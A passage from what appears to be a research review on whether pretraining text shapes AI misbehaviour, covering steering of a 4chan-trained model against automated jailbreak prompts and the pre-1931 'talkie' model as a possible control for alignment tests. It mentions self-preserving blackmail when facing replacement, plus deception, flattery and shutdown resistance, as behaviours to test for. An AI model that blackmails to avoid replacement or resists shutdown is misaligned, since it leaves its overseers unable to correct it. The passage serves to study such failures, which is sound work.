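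The benefit has limits. Strong steering damaged the model trained with 4chan text more than the one trained without it, raising its error in predicting ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with a rise from 2.60 to 2.88. Before steering, the two models were about equally easy to break with automatically generated attack prompts. After strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model with 4chan text and 46% on the other, a gap of only 15 prompts out of 200. A forum also differs from filtered web pages in slang, format and subject, and Li, Chen and colleagues didn't add an equal amount of text from a politer forum for comparison. Steering can also only be used against failures that someone has already noticed.

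### A model with almost no text about AI

Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove most text about AI from a modern corpus. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They wanted to study what a model can predict or invent without knowledge of the modern world, but the cutoff excluded text about AI more completely than the blocklist did. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

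Talkie's corpus should contain no chatbots, no Hal and no essays on AI risk. It does include some artificial minds, since *Frankenstein* dates from 1818 and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers called robots destroy humanity, reached English readers in the 1920s. Some later text also got through the date filter, and talkie knows a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

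A pair like this could help show whether AI failures depend on text about AI in the training data, but nobody appears to have tested talkie for misaligned behaviour. Levine and colleagues report results on language, arithmetic, general knowledge, programming and how unlikely the model rates later events, but not on deception, flattery, power seeking or resistance to shutdown.

Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the two corpora differ in much more than their text about AI:

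- **Subject matter.** Talkie's corpus lacks computing and everything else that happened or became known after 1930.
- **Type of text.** It consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. FineWeb consists of web pages, including informal writing of a kind that few publishers printed in 1930.
- **Examples of assistants.** Recent web text contains conversations with chatbots, and talkie's corpus should contain none.
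- **Values.** Talkie reflects the attitudes of its period, and its developers warn that it can be offensive.
- **Errors.** Software transcribed the old pages from scans. In the developers' tests, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning.

Talkie is also less capable than its twin. It did about as well on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, even after the developers excluded questions that make no sense from a 1930 point of view. A low rate of scheming could just mean that it schemes badly or misunderstands the scenario.

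Post-training brought some modern influence back. Levine and colleagues built their first example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during preference training, and finished with synthetic conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version answered in lists after this process, as modern assistants do. If the chat version of talkie flattered its users, the habit could have come from Claude. The version without post-training is better for testing where such a habit comes from, with both models given the same short set of example conversations.

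The scenarios would need rewriting too. A question about an AI that designs its successor means little to a model trained on almost no text about computers, and Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that talkie can't work out its own cut-off date. The blackmail test could feature a clerk who learns from the office letters that his employer is about to replace him and is having an affair. If talkie and its twin both chose blackmail, text about AI would not be necessary for that choice. Both might well choose it, since popular fiction of the period has many blackmailers, including the villain of a 1904 Sherlock Holmes story. If only the twin chose blackmail, any difference between the corpora could be the reason.
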